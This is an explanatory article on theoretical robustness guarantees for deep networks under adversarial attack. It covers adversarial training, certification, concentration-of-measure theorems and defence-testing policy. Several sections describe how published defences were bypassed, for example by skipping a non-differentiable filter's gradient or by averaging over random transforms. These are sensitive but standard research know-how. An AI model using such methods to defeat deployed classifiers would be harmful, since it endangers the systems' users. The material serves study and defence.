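# Theoretical guarantees of robustness for deep learning under attack

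## What is a robustness guarantee, and why can testing not supply one?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks on large collections of examples. A neural network is a layered mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Such networks are used to recognise faces, read medical scans and flag malware. An attacker can make a network give a wrong answer, often with high confidence, by altering an input too slightly for a person to notice. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues and Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found effective ways to construct such inputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces earlier forms of the attack to spam filters in 2004 and to theoretical work in 1988.

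A robustness guarantee is a mathematical proof that no harmful alteration to an input exists within stated limits. The usual way to judge a model is to count its errors on test data, but this does not show what happens on inputs that nobody tried.

### Classifiers and attackers

Most of the theory is about classifiers. A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a list of pixel values) and computes a score for each class. Its output, f(x), is the class with the highest score, and the gap between that score and the next highest is the margin. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier gives a wrong output.

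Researchers define "slightly" and "attacker" in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model, while a poisoning attack alters its training data, sometimes to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

NIST classifies attackers by their knowledge of the system. White-box attackers know everything about it, black-box attackers know little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Keeping the system secret gives limited protection, because recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker without any access can train a substitute model and craft altered inputs that fool it, and these often fool the real target too.

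Researchers measure the size of the change with a perturbation norm. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, and each number runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every one of those numbers by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. If every number changes by the full eight steps, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 that researchers commonly set for the same images. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little unless it states both the norm and the size.

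These limits stand in for the condition that a person would still give the same answer. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) calls them somewhat arbitrary and conservative because, although everyone agrees that all images within a tiny distance of a cat photograph show a cat, the true region of cat photographs is presumably much larger and has no simple shape.

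### A linear classifier, worked through

A linear classifier is simple enough that we can work out its robustness by hand. With two classes, it computes a single score, w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a list of weights, one per input coordinate, and b is a constant. It outputs one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The inputs with score zero form the decision boundary.

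Suppose the attacker has an ℓ2 budget. The most efficient move is straight along the direction of w, where a step of length t changes the score by t times ‖w‖₂, the length of w. The distance from x to the boundary is therefore

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

If no change to the input below a given size can flip the output, that is a full guarantee. It covers every attack below that size, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

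With an ℓ∞ budget of ε the attacker does something different: push every coordinate by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all the effects point the same way. Each coordinate contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the score moves by

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that the score therefore moves by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of coordinates. This movement grows with n, while the change to any one coordinate stays at ε, so in high dimension many changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the output.

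Suppose n is 3,072, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and an image has a score of 0.9. The absolute weights sum to 30.72, so an attacker with ε = 8/255 can move the score by 0.96 and flip the answer. If random noise instead moves each coordinate up or down by 8/255, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by less than 0.02. The attacker's change is about 55 times as strong as noise of the same size, a ratio roughly equal to the square root of 3,072. A model can therefore classify images correctly in every test with random noise and still misclassify them under attack.

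The same thing happens with real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it erred on 1.6% of the test images. After they changed each pixel by 0.25, a quarter of its range, in the worst direction for the model, it erred on 99%. The original images are nearly pure black and white, and people still read them easily after the change. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general condition for a linear classifier without the constant b: small attacks are possible whenever |w·x| is far smaller than the length of w.

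It is less clear how much of this applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Their fast gradient sign method treats the network as linear around x and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. This single step made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of altered digits, but the method can work even if the explanation is wrong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation on networks that consist of many linear pieces joined together. If it were right, an input and its attacked version should lie on the same piece. They did not, and the attack direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. A cautious conclusion is that high dimension is enough to produce adversarial examples,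 and that deep networks add complications of their own. An important one here is that nobody has a simple formula for the distance from an input to a deep network's boundary.

### Adversarial training

Without a formula, the obvious remedy is to attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this idea its standard form. Ordinary training chooses the weights θ to make the average loss L small. Adversarial training chooses them to make the average worst-case loss small:

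minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed changes δ ].

The attacker looks for the inner maximum, and the defender trains the network to make that maximum as small as possible. If the defender could compute the maximum exactly and bring it close to zero, the network would resist every allowed attack on those examples.

Nobody can find the highest loss within the allowed range for a large network in reasonable time. The loss, as a function of the perturbation δ, has many separate peaks, and the highest may be anywhere. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point within the allowed range and repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss, moving the result back into range if it falls outside. To check the approximation, they ran this from 100,000 random starting points around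 each of several images. The peaks they reached were far apart but almost equally high, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks might still exist.

Any attack the search finds has a loss at or below the true maximum. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Lowering that bound need not lower the worst-case loss itself, so adversarial training does not guarantee robustness.

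In practice the method works fairly well. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack algorithms. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an undefended network has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% on attacked ones. In April 2026, the best model on the leaderboard scored 73.71% under attack. It was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

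Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with undefended models of the same or a similar design. On that CIFAR-10 task, the adversarially trained models lost 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on average, and across four benchmarks the average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points. Training against ℓ∞ changes also gives only limited resistance to other kinds of change.

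### What testing can establish

Those figures for accuracy under attack all measure empirical robustness, i.e., accuracy against the attacks that someone tried. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that a tester who finds n inputs that cause failure knows only that there are at least n, while security requires knowing that there are at most n. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said of ordinary software that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

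A tester cannot try every allowed change to an image. Around a single CIFAR-10 image, a limit of 8/255 allows 17 values for each of 3,072 numbers (ignoring those near the ends of the range), or roughly 10 to the power 3,780 images. Testing a random sample can show that failures are rare among inputs from the same source as the training data, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. In the linear example above, random noise would almost never produce the change that an attacker computes in one line.

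Past defences suggest that this worry is more than theoretical. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their inventors had argued that all nine resisted white-box attackers, but none had offered a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients. Attack algorithms follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. These seven defences made the gradient unreliable, so the algorithms failed to find adversarial examples that still existed.

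The attacks were simple to repair once someone had spotted why they failed. Some defences, for example, passed the image through a cleaning filter that has no usable gradient. Because the filter barely changes the image, the attacker can run it as normal but treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack. Against defences that transform the input at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

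Athalye and colleagues used these methods to break six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Four of them had 0% accuracy under attack. Some later accounts, including *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), say that all seven were defeated, but the seventh kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The two defences that did not depend on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues left out two other defences from the same conference because those came with proofs.

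More careful testing helped less than expected. Researchers began to use adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen newer defences whose inventors had already tried such attacks themselves. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. The filter trick from 2018 still affects results at the top of the field. One model on RobustBench scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, until an attack using that trick reduced its score to 73.10%.

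None of this shows that every defence will fall. Adversarial training has held up. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and after years of better attacks, RobustBench now lists their method at 44.04%. This record is a good reason to expect no sudden collapse, but it does not limit how far the next attack could lower accuracy. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker has to demonstrate only one successful attack, whereas a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

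### Stating the guarantee exactly

The definition of what the defender must show is short. A classifier f is ε-robust at a point x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε.

A robustness guarantee is a claim about every case in a set, so testing can refute it with one counterexample but can confirm it only by checking every case.

A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an input and a size ε and tries to prove this statement. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may return "unknown". A certificate is the proof for one input, and the certified radius is the size of change it covers. Some methods obtain certificates by analysing a finished network, and others by building the network so that its sensitivity is known in advance.

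Brau and colleagues define a model's robust accuracy at ε as the probability that a random example is both correctly classified and ε-robust. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. For larger ε, computing it exactly for a deep network is usually infeasible, but two quantities measured on a test set bound it. Certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that carry a certificate of radius at least ε, is a lower bound. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a stronger attack can only reduce it.

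One small network on RobustBench has a provable accuracy of 32.24%, just below its 32.64% accuracy under attack. No attack within that threat model, including any invented later, can reduce its accuracy on those test images below 32.24%. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The leading network has a much higher accuracy under attack, 73.71%, but the leaderboard gives no provable figure for it, so a stronger attack might lower that number.

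A model with low certified accuracy may still be robust. Brau and colleagues distinguish being robust from being provably robust, and give an example of each without the other. A deep network may be hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier has an exact certificate for any input, but if its inputs lie close to the decision boundary, those certificates cover only very small perturbations. A verifier may therefore return "unknown" because the network is not robust or because the proof method is too weak.

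A certificate also shows only that the output is stable, not that it is correct. If the model labels a lorry as a ship, a certificate for that image proves that the model will label every image in the neighbourhood as a ship. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. It would earn a certificate everywhere and be useless, and the certificates would not reveal whether an attacker had already tampered with the input. Robust accuracy screens out such a classifier because it counts only correct answers, but measuring it requires labels, which test images have and the inputs to a model in use lack.

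## Why do researchers say that practice has outrun theory in security and defence?

The US Defense Department wants to bring AI quickly into warfighting and office work, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026). Most deep networks, however, have no robustness guarantee. When researchers say that practice has outrun theory, they mean that people have begun to rely on these systems before anyone can predict when they will fail. Their argument starts from how engineers approve other dangerous machines.

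### The argument from engineering

Engineers can predict how a bridge will bear combinations of lorries and wind that they never tested. They have equations for calculating the stress in each beam from the load, and they have tested enough steel to know that the equations hold. Jets and rockets rest on similar mathematical foundations. DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), an announcement from the US Defense Department's research agency, contrasts them with generative AI (systems that produce text or images), whose behaviour nobody knows how to guarantee. For example, rewording a question can change a chatbot's answer.

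Deep learning has no equations that predict how a network will behave on inputs between those tested, so a correct answer on one picture gives no assurance about a nearly identical one. A beam that holds ten tonnes, by contrast, will also hold nine. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, illustrated this problem in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) with an example from Goodfellow and colleagues. A network classifies a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence once an attacker has added a faint pattern.

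JASON attributed the difficulty to a network's weights, which can number in the billions and depend on the training data, the order of the data and the training algorithm. Two networks trained for the same job can agree on ordinary inputs and differ on rare ones. Most models also need periodic retraining, so what testers learn about the rare failures of one version may not hold for the next. JASON called a network's response to all possible inputs "unknowable". That is a fair description of a large network over its whole range of inputs, but it is too strong as a general rule, because a verifier can sometimes determine the response to every input in a small region.

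Without predictive equations, engineers have to count errors, and the counts are far too high. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares an accuracy of 97.0% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The accuracy figure comes from a 2019 paper. The network's error rate is 30 million times too high, and at 99.9% accuracy it would still be a million times too high. Testing could hardly confirm that a network met the requirement. If the requirement applies to each decision, a tester who wants 95% confidence needs about three billion independent trials without a failure, and has to start again after retraining.

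Safety engineers routinely combine imperfect parts to make a system more reliable. Suppose a camera system and a laser sensor each miss one obstacle in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But an attacker looks for inputs on which both fail, so the failures can no longer be treated as independent. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST report on attacks and defences, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have already found efficient ways to attack several kinds of input at once. They add that combining kinds of input does not seem to improve robustness if the model trains on clean data alone.

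The same reasoning applies to any failure rate. If a model fails on one input in a billion, an ordinary user will probably never see it happen, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform under attack. The undefended CIFAR-10 network described earlier would do well in a trial under ordinary conditions but fail every time under attack. JASON concluded that the Defense Department's tests would have to probe beyond expected behaviour.

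### Which theory is missing?

People who say that theory lags behind practice are often talking about different problems. Some want to know why networks generalise, some why they are fragile, and others how to certify them. Solving one of these problems might not solve the others.

A network generalises if it does about as well on new examples as on its training examples. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, define the generalisation gap as the difference between a classifier's expected loss on the whole source of data and its average loss on the training set. They write that the theory of deep learning "lags far behind its empirical success." Theory does better with simpler models. In a talk at ICLR (2017), the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht showed a bound on expected test error that is proportional to

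1 / (margin × √n),

where n is the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves the bound. Recht posed it as an open challenge to find comparable bounds that explain how deep networks behave in experiments.

Patrick Shafto, who manages DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified programme (AIQ), made a related complaint in the abstract of a 2026 keynote, *Combining theory and benchmarks*. He wrote that evaluation of AI models is "almost exclusively empirical" and that there is essentially no way to guarantee or even predict how a model will perform once in use. His complaint is about performance in general, with or without an attacker. Even a perfect theory of generalisation would still describe averages, so it would not rule out the rare input that an attacker searches for.

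The fragility of deep networks is a separate puzzle. Like the linear classifier in the previous section, most of them withstand random noise far better than a crafted change. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the decision boundary as far from the image in most directions and very close in a few. Nobody has fully explained why training produces a boundary with this shape.

DARPA announced its GARD programme, on defences against deception, on 12 February 2019. Its main theoretical complaint, in *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), was that the field "lacks a comprehensive theoretical understanding of ML vulnerabilities." DARPA described an arms race in which each defence worked only against particular attacks and new attacks soon got round it. It also thought researchers often judged robustness by simplistic measures with little relevance to security. It made a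 partial exception for adversarial training, though it considered the method slow and its protection too narrow.

*Security for AI*, a short report from a 2022 meeting of the US National Science Foundation's cybersecurity programme, lists "missing theoretical foundations" among the gaps in AI security. Alvaro Velasquez of the Air Force Research Laboratory wrote it with three academics, and they were giving their own views, not the government's. Velasquez, Ewetz and colleagues elaborate little on the phrase. Their most specific complaint is that researchers favour perturbation norms because, in their view, the mathematics is easier, even though these norms are a poor measure of how different two inputs are.

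Certification doesn't depend on either of these explanations. The certificate for a linear classifier in the previous section used only the weights and the input, so it holds however the weights were obtained. A verifier for deep networks also analyses the finished network, so researchers could learn to certify networks without understanding why training works. Even if they fully explained fragility, a robustness proof for a large model could still take too much computation.

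JASON was concerned mostly with certification. It used a scheme that the software engineer Mary Shaw published in 1990 to describe how a technology matures. The technology starts as a craft, becomes a commercial product that people still build by trial and error, and turns into professional engineering only once it has a science behind it. Compiler writing, which produces the programs that translate code for a machine to run, has reached the final stage. JASON placed deep learning early in the commercial stage and judged it weak on the engineering "ilities", such as reliability, verifiability and "attackability".

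Eight years later the National Academies committee described a further obstacle. An ordinary component has a written specification, but a learned component is specified by its training examples. Verification requires an exact statement to prove, and nobody has written one for a task such as recognising pedestrians. Theorists favour robustness to small changes partly because they can state it without defining a pedestrian's appearance.

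Cost is another obstacle. Vassilev and colleagues observe that formal verification has long been used in avionics and cryptography, but mainly where regulations demand it, because it is so expensive. For neural networks, it would also have to handle far larger models and keep up with frequent code changes. Many machine-learning tasks still have no theoretically secure algorithm, so they consider the design of defences "inherently ad hoc and fallible".

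These complaints are somewhat more credible because such different bodies made them over nearly a decade. DARPA's statements are weaker independent evidence than the others, since the agency was proposing to spend money on closing the gap it described. Committees of scientists also tend to recommend more research, but the arithmetic about error rates does not depend on anyone's interests.

### Useful machines have often come before their theory

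The best-known dispute over whether this gap between practice and theory matters took place in December 2017, after Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an influential older paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant the field relied increasingly on tricks that worked well but that people understood poorly.

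Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before the aerodynamics of flight. LeCun thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only after it has become important in practice.

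LeCun also thought that insisting on theory had done damage. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good experimental results, because nobody could prove that training would converge. They turned to methods that had proofs but worked less well. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

The two sides disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggested. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigour they chiefly meant better experiments, controlled like those physicists run, and that they did not want the field to slow down. They also corrected one of their examples, in which a change in rounding had made a training run fail. A colleague found that the change had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and caused divisions by zero, which is an ordinary software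 bug. They stood by two other cases, in which adding the same numbers in a different order could lead training to a very different result.

LeCun's history is a good argument for building things that nobody fully understands, but a weaker one for relying on them against an opponent. Telescopes and steam engines have no opponent looking for ways to make them fail, so a steam engine that has run safely for years gives some evidence about next year. Cryptography is a closer precedent because code-breakers do search for weaknesses. The Windows on Theory post, whose writer teaches cryptography, likewise compares the field before the theoretical work of Claude Shannon, and of Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, to alchemy. This precedent also gives LeCun some support, since people used ciphers long before they had that theory.

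The street-light objection is more awkward for researchers who work on guarantees. Much of their work deals with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, and if Velasquez and colleagues are right, this is largely because those changes are mathematically convenient. A sticker on a road sign changes a small part of the image a great deal, so it falls outside a small ℓ∞ limit. A defence ministry could therefore pay for sound proofs that don't cover the attacks it actually faces.

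### How much does the gap matter in the field?

Some evidence supports that worry. RAND, a US research organisation, studied attacks meant to hide objects from the Defense Department's AI systems. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) found that many of these attacks are infeasible to design and deploy in a real operation, although academic papers give the impression that most of these systems are in constant danger. The attacks require too much knowledge of the target or an impractical way of delivering the altered input. An enemy can also hide things with older techniques that do not involve attacking the algorithm.

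This makes some attacks a less urgent concern, but it does not close the theoretical gap. The study examined only attacks that aim to hide objects, and its conclusion depends on what the attacker knows. Such attacks would be somewhat easier if the model had leaked or if the military had adapted it from a public one.

A successful attack could also have larger consequences than one missed object. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study that RAND Europe carried out for the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and published on 29 September, examines how attacks on military AI and critical infrastructure could affect strategic stability, including their effects on credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. Attribution, or working out who was responsible, matters a great deal if a commander has to decide whether a strange output is a fault or a hostile act.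 RAND Europe found that little of the research on AI and strategy covers the disruption of these systems, and that proposals for governing military AI rarely address it. Better mathematics alone would not correct this lag in policy, but the lag does mean that governments are coming to depend on these systems without having worked out what happens when someone interferes with them.

### Continuous testing as an alternative to proof

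A ministry that needs working systems this year cannot wait for a theory, and the practical alternative is to test more often and more realistically. On 11 March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose an "evaluation harness" under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. Its partner on the project is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The harness would be a common set of tools for testing any vendor's AI systems against the government's criteria. Companies had until 24 March to reply.

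According to DefenseScoop, the specification goes beyond fixed tests to include continuous monitoring, simulated network failures and automated red-teaming, in which software attacks the model with hostile prompts and known attack patterns. The benchmarks must also resist gaming, so that vendors cannot score highly without the ability being tested. The defence correspondent Michael Peck quotes a further requirement to find out whether people and AI achieve better results together than either does alone.

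Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST is also setting up a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. In *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Federation of American Scientists urges the Defense Department to make benchmarks a formal part of its testing, because they can screen out weak systems and expose risky behaviour before deployment.

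Testing has advantages over proof. It works on models far too large for a verifier, and testers can repeat it whenever a vendor releases a new version. It can also measure things that nobody knows how to state as a theorem, such as the workload on a human operator.

An automated test harness can try only the attacks its builders put into it or its software can discover, and Velasquez and colleagues note that human attackers have often done much better than automated ones. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their inventors' own tests. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend such testing, arguing that it can block many routes of attack and make the rest too much trouble for most attackers. An attacker with a state's resources may well persist, and Vassilev and colleagues advise organisations that use models in high-stakes settings to consider safeguards beyond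 adversarial testing.

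## Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

Robustness can be guaranteed only if robust classifiers can exist. In 2018 four groups published proofs that, for certain kinds of data, any classifier that makes even a few mistakes, or in some versions any classifier at all, has adversarial examples close to almost every input, regardless of its architecture or training method. But each proof relies on an assumption about the data, and later measurements suggest that standard datasets of small images do not fit these assumptions well enough for the theorems to explain why networks fail.

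### Concentration of measure

The theorems rest on concentration of measure, the geometric fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies near any set that is not tiny. On an ordinary globe, a cap around the North Pole that covers 1% of the surface is far from most places. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator and is close to most points.

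The effect is easiest to calculate for Gaussian data, where each of the n coordinates is an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let E be the error set, the inputs that a classifier gets wrong, and let p be its probability. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can push an input into E if it lies within distance ε of E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, from the 1970s, gives the least probability that such inputs can have:

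probability of lying within ε of E ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The two sides are equal when E is a half-space, which is the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary. Then only an input's position along the direction perpendicular to the boundary matters. The errors are the inputs whose position is below Φ⁻¹(p), and a step of length ε can reach an error from any position below Φ⁻¹(p) + ε. Any other error set with the same probability p is at least as easy to reach.

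If the error rate p is 1%, the threshold is −2.33. A budget of 2.33 moves it to zero, which puts half of all inputs within reach, and a budget of 4.65 puts 99% within reach. The number of dimensions n does not appear in the formula, but a typical input has length √n, which is about 55 for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, so a budget of 4.65 is only about 8% of the input's length. Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the budget needed to reach 99% of inputs by only about half, from 4.65 to 7.08.

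However, the same data can be hopeless to defend under ℓ2 and fairly safe under ℓ∞. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) showed that the same formula holds for this data when ε is an ℓ∞ limit. The best error set is then a half-space that depends on one coordinate. With this error set, an attacker who may move every coordinate by a full standard deviation, which would ruin any picture, can raise a 5% error rate only to 26%.

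### What each theorem assumes

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point is on. The data were spread evenly over the spheres. After training on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack algorithm nevertheless found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

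"Adversarial Spheres" proves that, for any model classifying points from two concentric spheres in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most proportional to Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Three networks with different architectures all came close to that limit, so their architecture did not explain why errors were so near. The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and with enough data, a simple network whose hidden units square their inputs learned to separate the spheres perfectly.

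*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the result to every space that concentrates, including spheres, cubes and Gaussian data. The proof has two steps. First, if the error set is not tiny, at least half of the space must lie near it, because otherwise more than half would be far from it, which concentration forbids. Second, almost everything lies near that half, and so near the error set. This result also assumes that the classifier already makes some errors.

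Their result also covers data with independent coordinates, when the attacker may change a limited number of coordinates by any amount. With 3,072 coordinates and a 1% error rate, changing 169 of them is enough to make 99% of inputs fail. Pixels in a photograph are far from independent, since neighbouring ones usually have nearly the same colour.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) used a more realistic model of images in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. They assumed that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a list of Gaussian random numbers into a picture. In the simplest version, the generator has a Lipschitz constant L, so a change of size t in the random numbers changes the picture by at most L times t. If no class covers more than half of the images, changing an image by 2L is enough to alter the classifier's output on over 80% of them. This holds even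 for a classifier that makes no errors.

The theorem's conclusion would also apply to people, since a person who labels pictures is a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if small changes do not fool people, then the theorem's model of natural images, a smooth generator with very many random inputs, cannot be correct.

They also estimated the limit for real tasks, using a trained generator with 100 random inputs. On CIFAR-10, a change of 10% of an image's length should be enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. An adversarially trained network failed on a quarter of them after a change of 0.2%, so even if the limit is right, robustness could improve up to fifty-fold.

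Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assumed only that images of a class do not crowd too closely together. They treated an image as a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, and wrote U for the class's peak density compared with an even spread over the cube. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, a random image from that class is either already wrong or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an error, with probability at least

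1 − U e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

If U is 1, the formula guarantees that an attacker with a budget of 1 can succeed on 99.97% of the class, but such a class fills the whole cube evenly, so its images are just noise. If the class instead evenly fills a smaller cube with sides half as long, U in 3,072 dimensions is 2 to the power 3,072, and the formula guarantees nothing until the budget ε passes 18, far above the usual limit of 0.5. Real images are probably much more concentrated than this, so the theorem is true of them but may have no practical consequence.

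Shafahi and colleagues also challenged the common belief that high dimension itself makes classifiers easy to fool. They enlarged the handwritten digits of MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height doubles the ℓ2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier, so the change stays the same in proportion to the image. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have nearly as many pixel values. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They put this down to the greater variety of the photographs, and called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

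*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applied the same kind of geometry to convolutional networks (a standard design for images) with random weights. Training makes weights far from random, so we can infer little about trained networks from this result.

### Do real images concentrate?

If photographs concentrated as Gaussian data do under ℓ2, a small expansion of any error set covering 5% of them would cover most of them. A single set that grows only a little would refute this, so researchers have looked for sets that grow as little as possible.

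In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues drew boxes around dense clusters of images and took everything outside the boxes as the error set. Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces instead and found sets that grow much less when expanded. The table gives the share of test images inside each set before and after it is expanded by an ℓ∞ limit.

| Images and ℓ∞ limit | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues |
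| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, concentration therefore does not prevent a classifier with about 5% ordinary error from having only about 6% error under attack. The best network on the RobustBench leaderboard fails on 26% of images under attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues also compared their error set with a trained network at a similar ordinary error rate. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 12.70% ordinary error and 52.96% error under attack, while the error set had 14.22% and 29.21%.

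The estimates have changed a lot with the search method. On MNIST, the 2019 measurements suggested that the same training method was close to the limit: its error rate under attack was 10.70%, and the estimated minimum was 8.28%. The half-space search casts doubt on this. Any such search gives only an upper bound on the minimum error, because a better set than the one it finds may exist.

Gilmer and colleagues saw signs of this in their paper. They found a half-space that contains 1% of the MNIST digits but lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. This is probably because digits, unlike a sphere, which varies equally in every direction, vary a great deal in a few directions and little in the rest. An error set at the far end of a direction with large variation is far from most images. The Gaussian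 formula shows the same effect, since the ℓ2 budget ε has to be divided by the largest standard deviation in any direction when the coordinates vary by different amounts.

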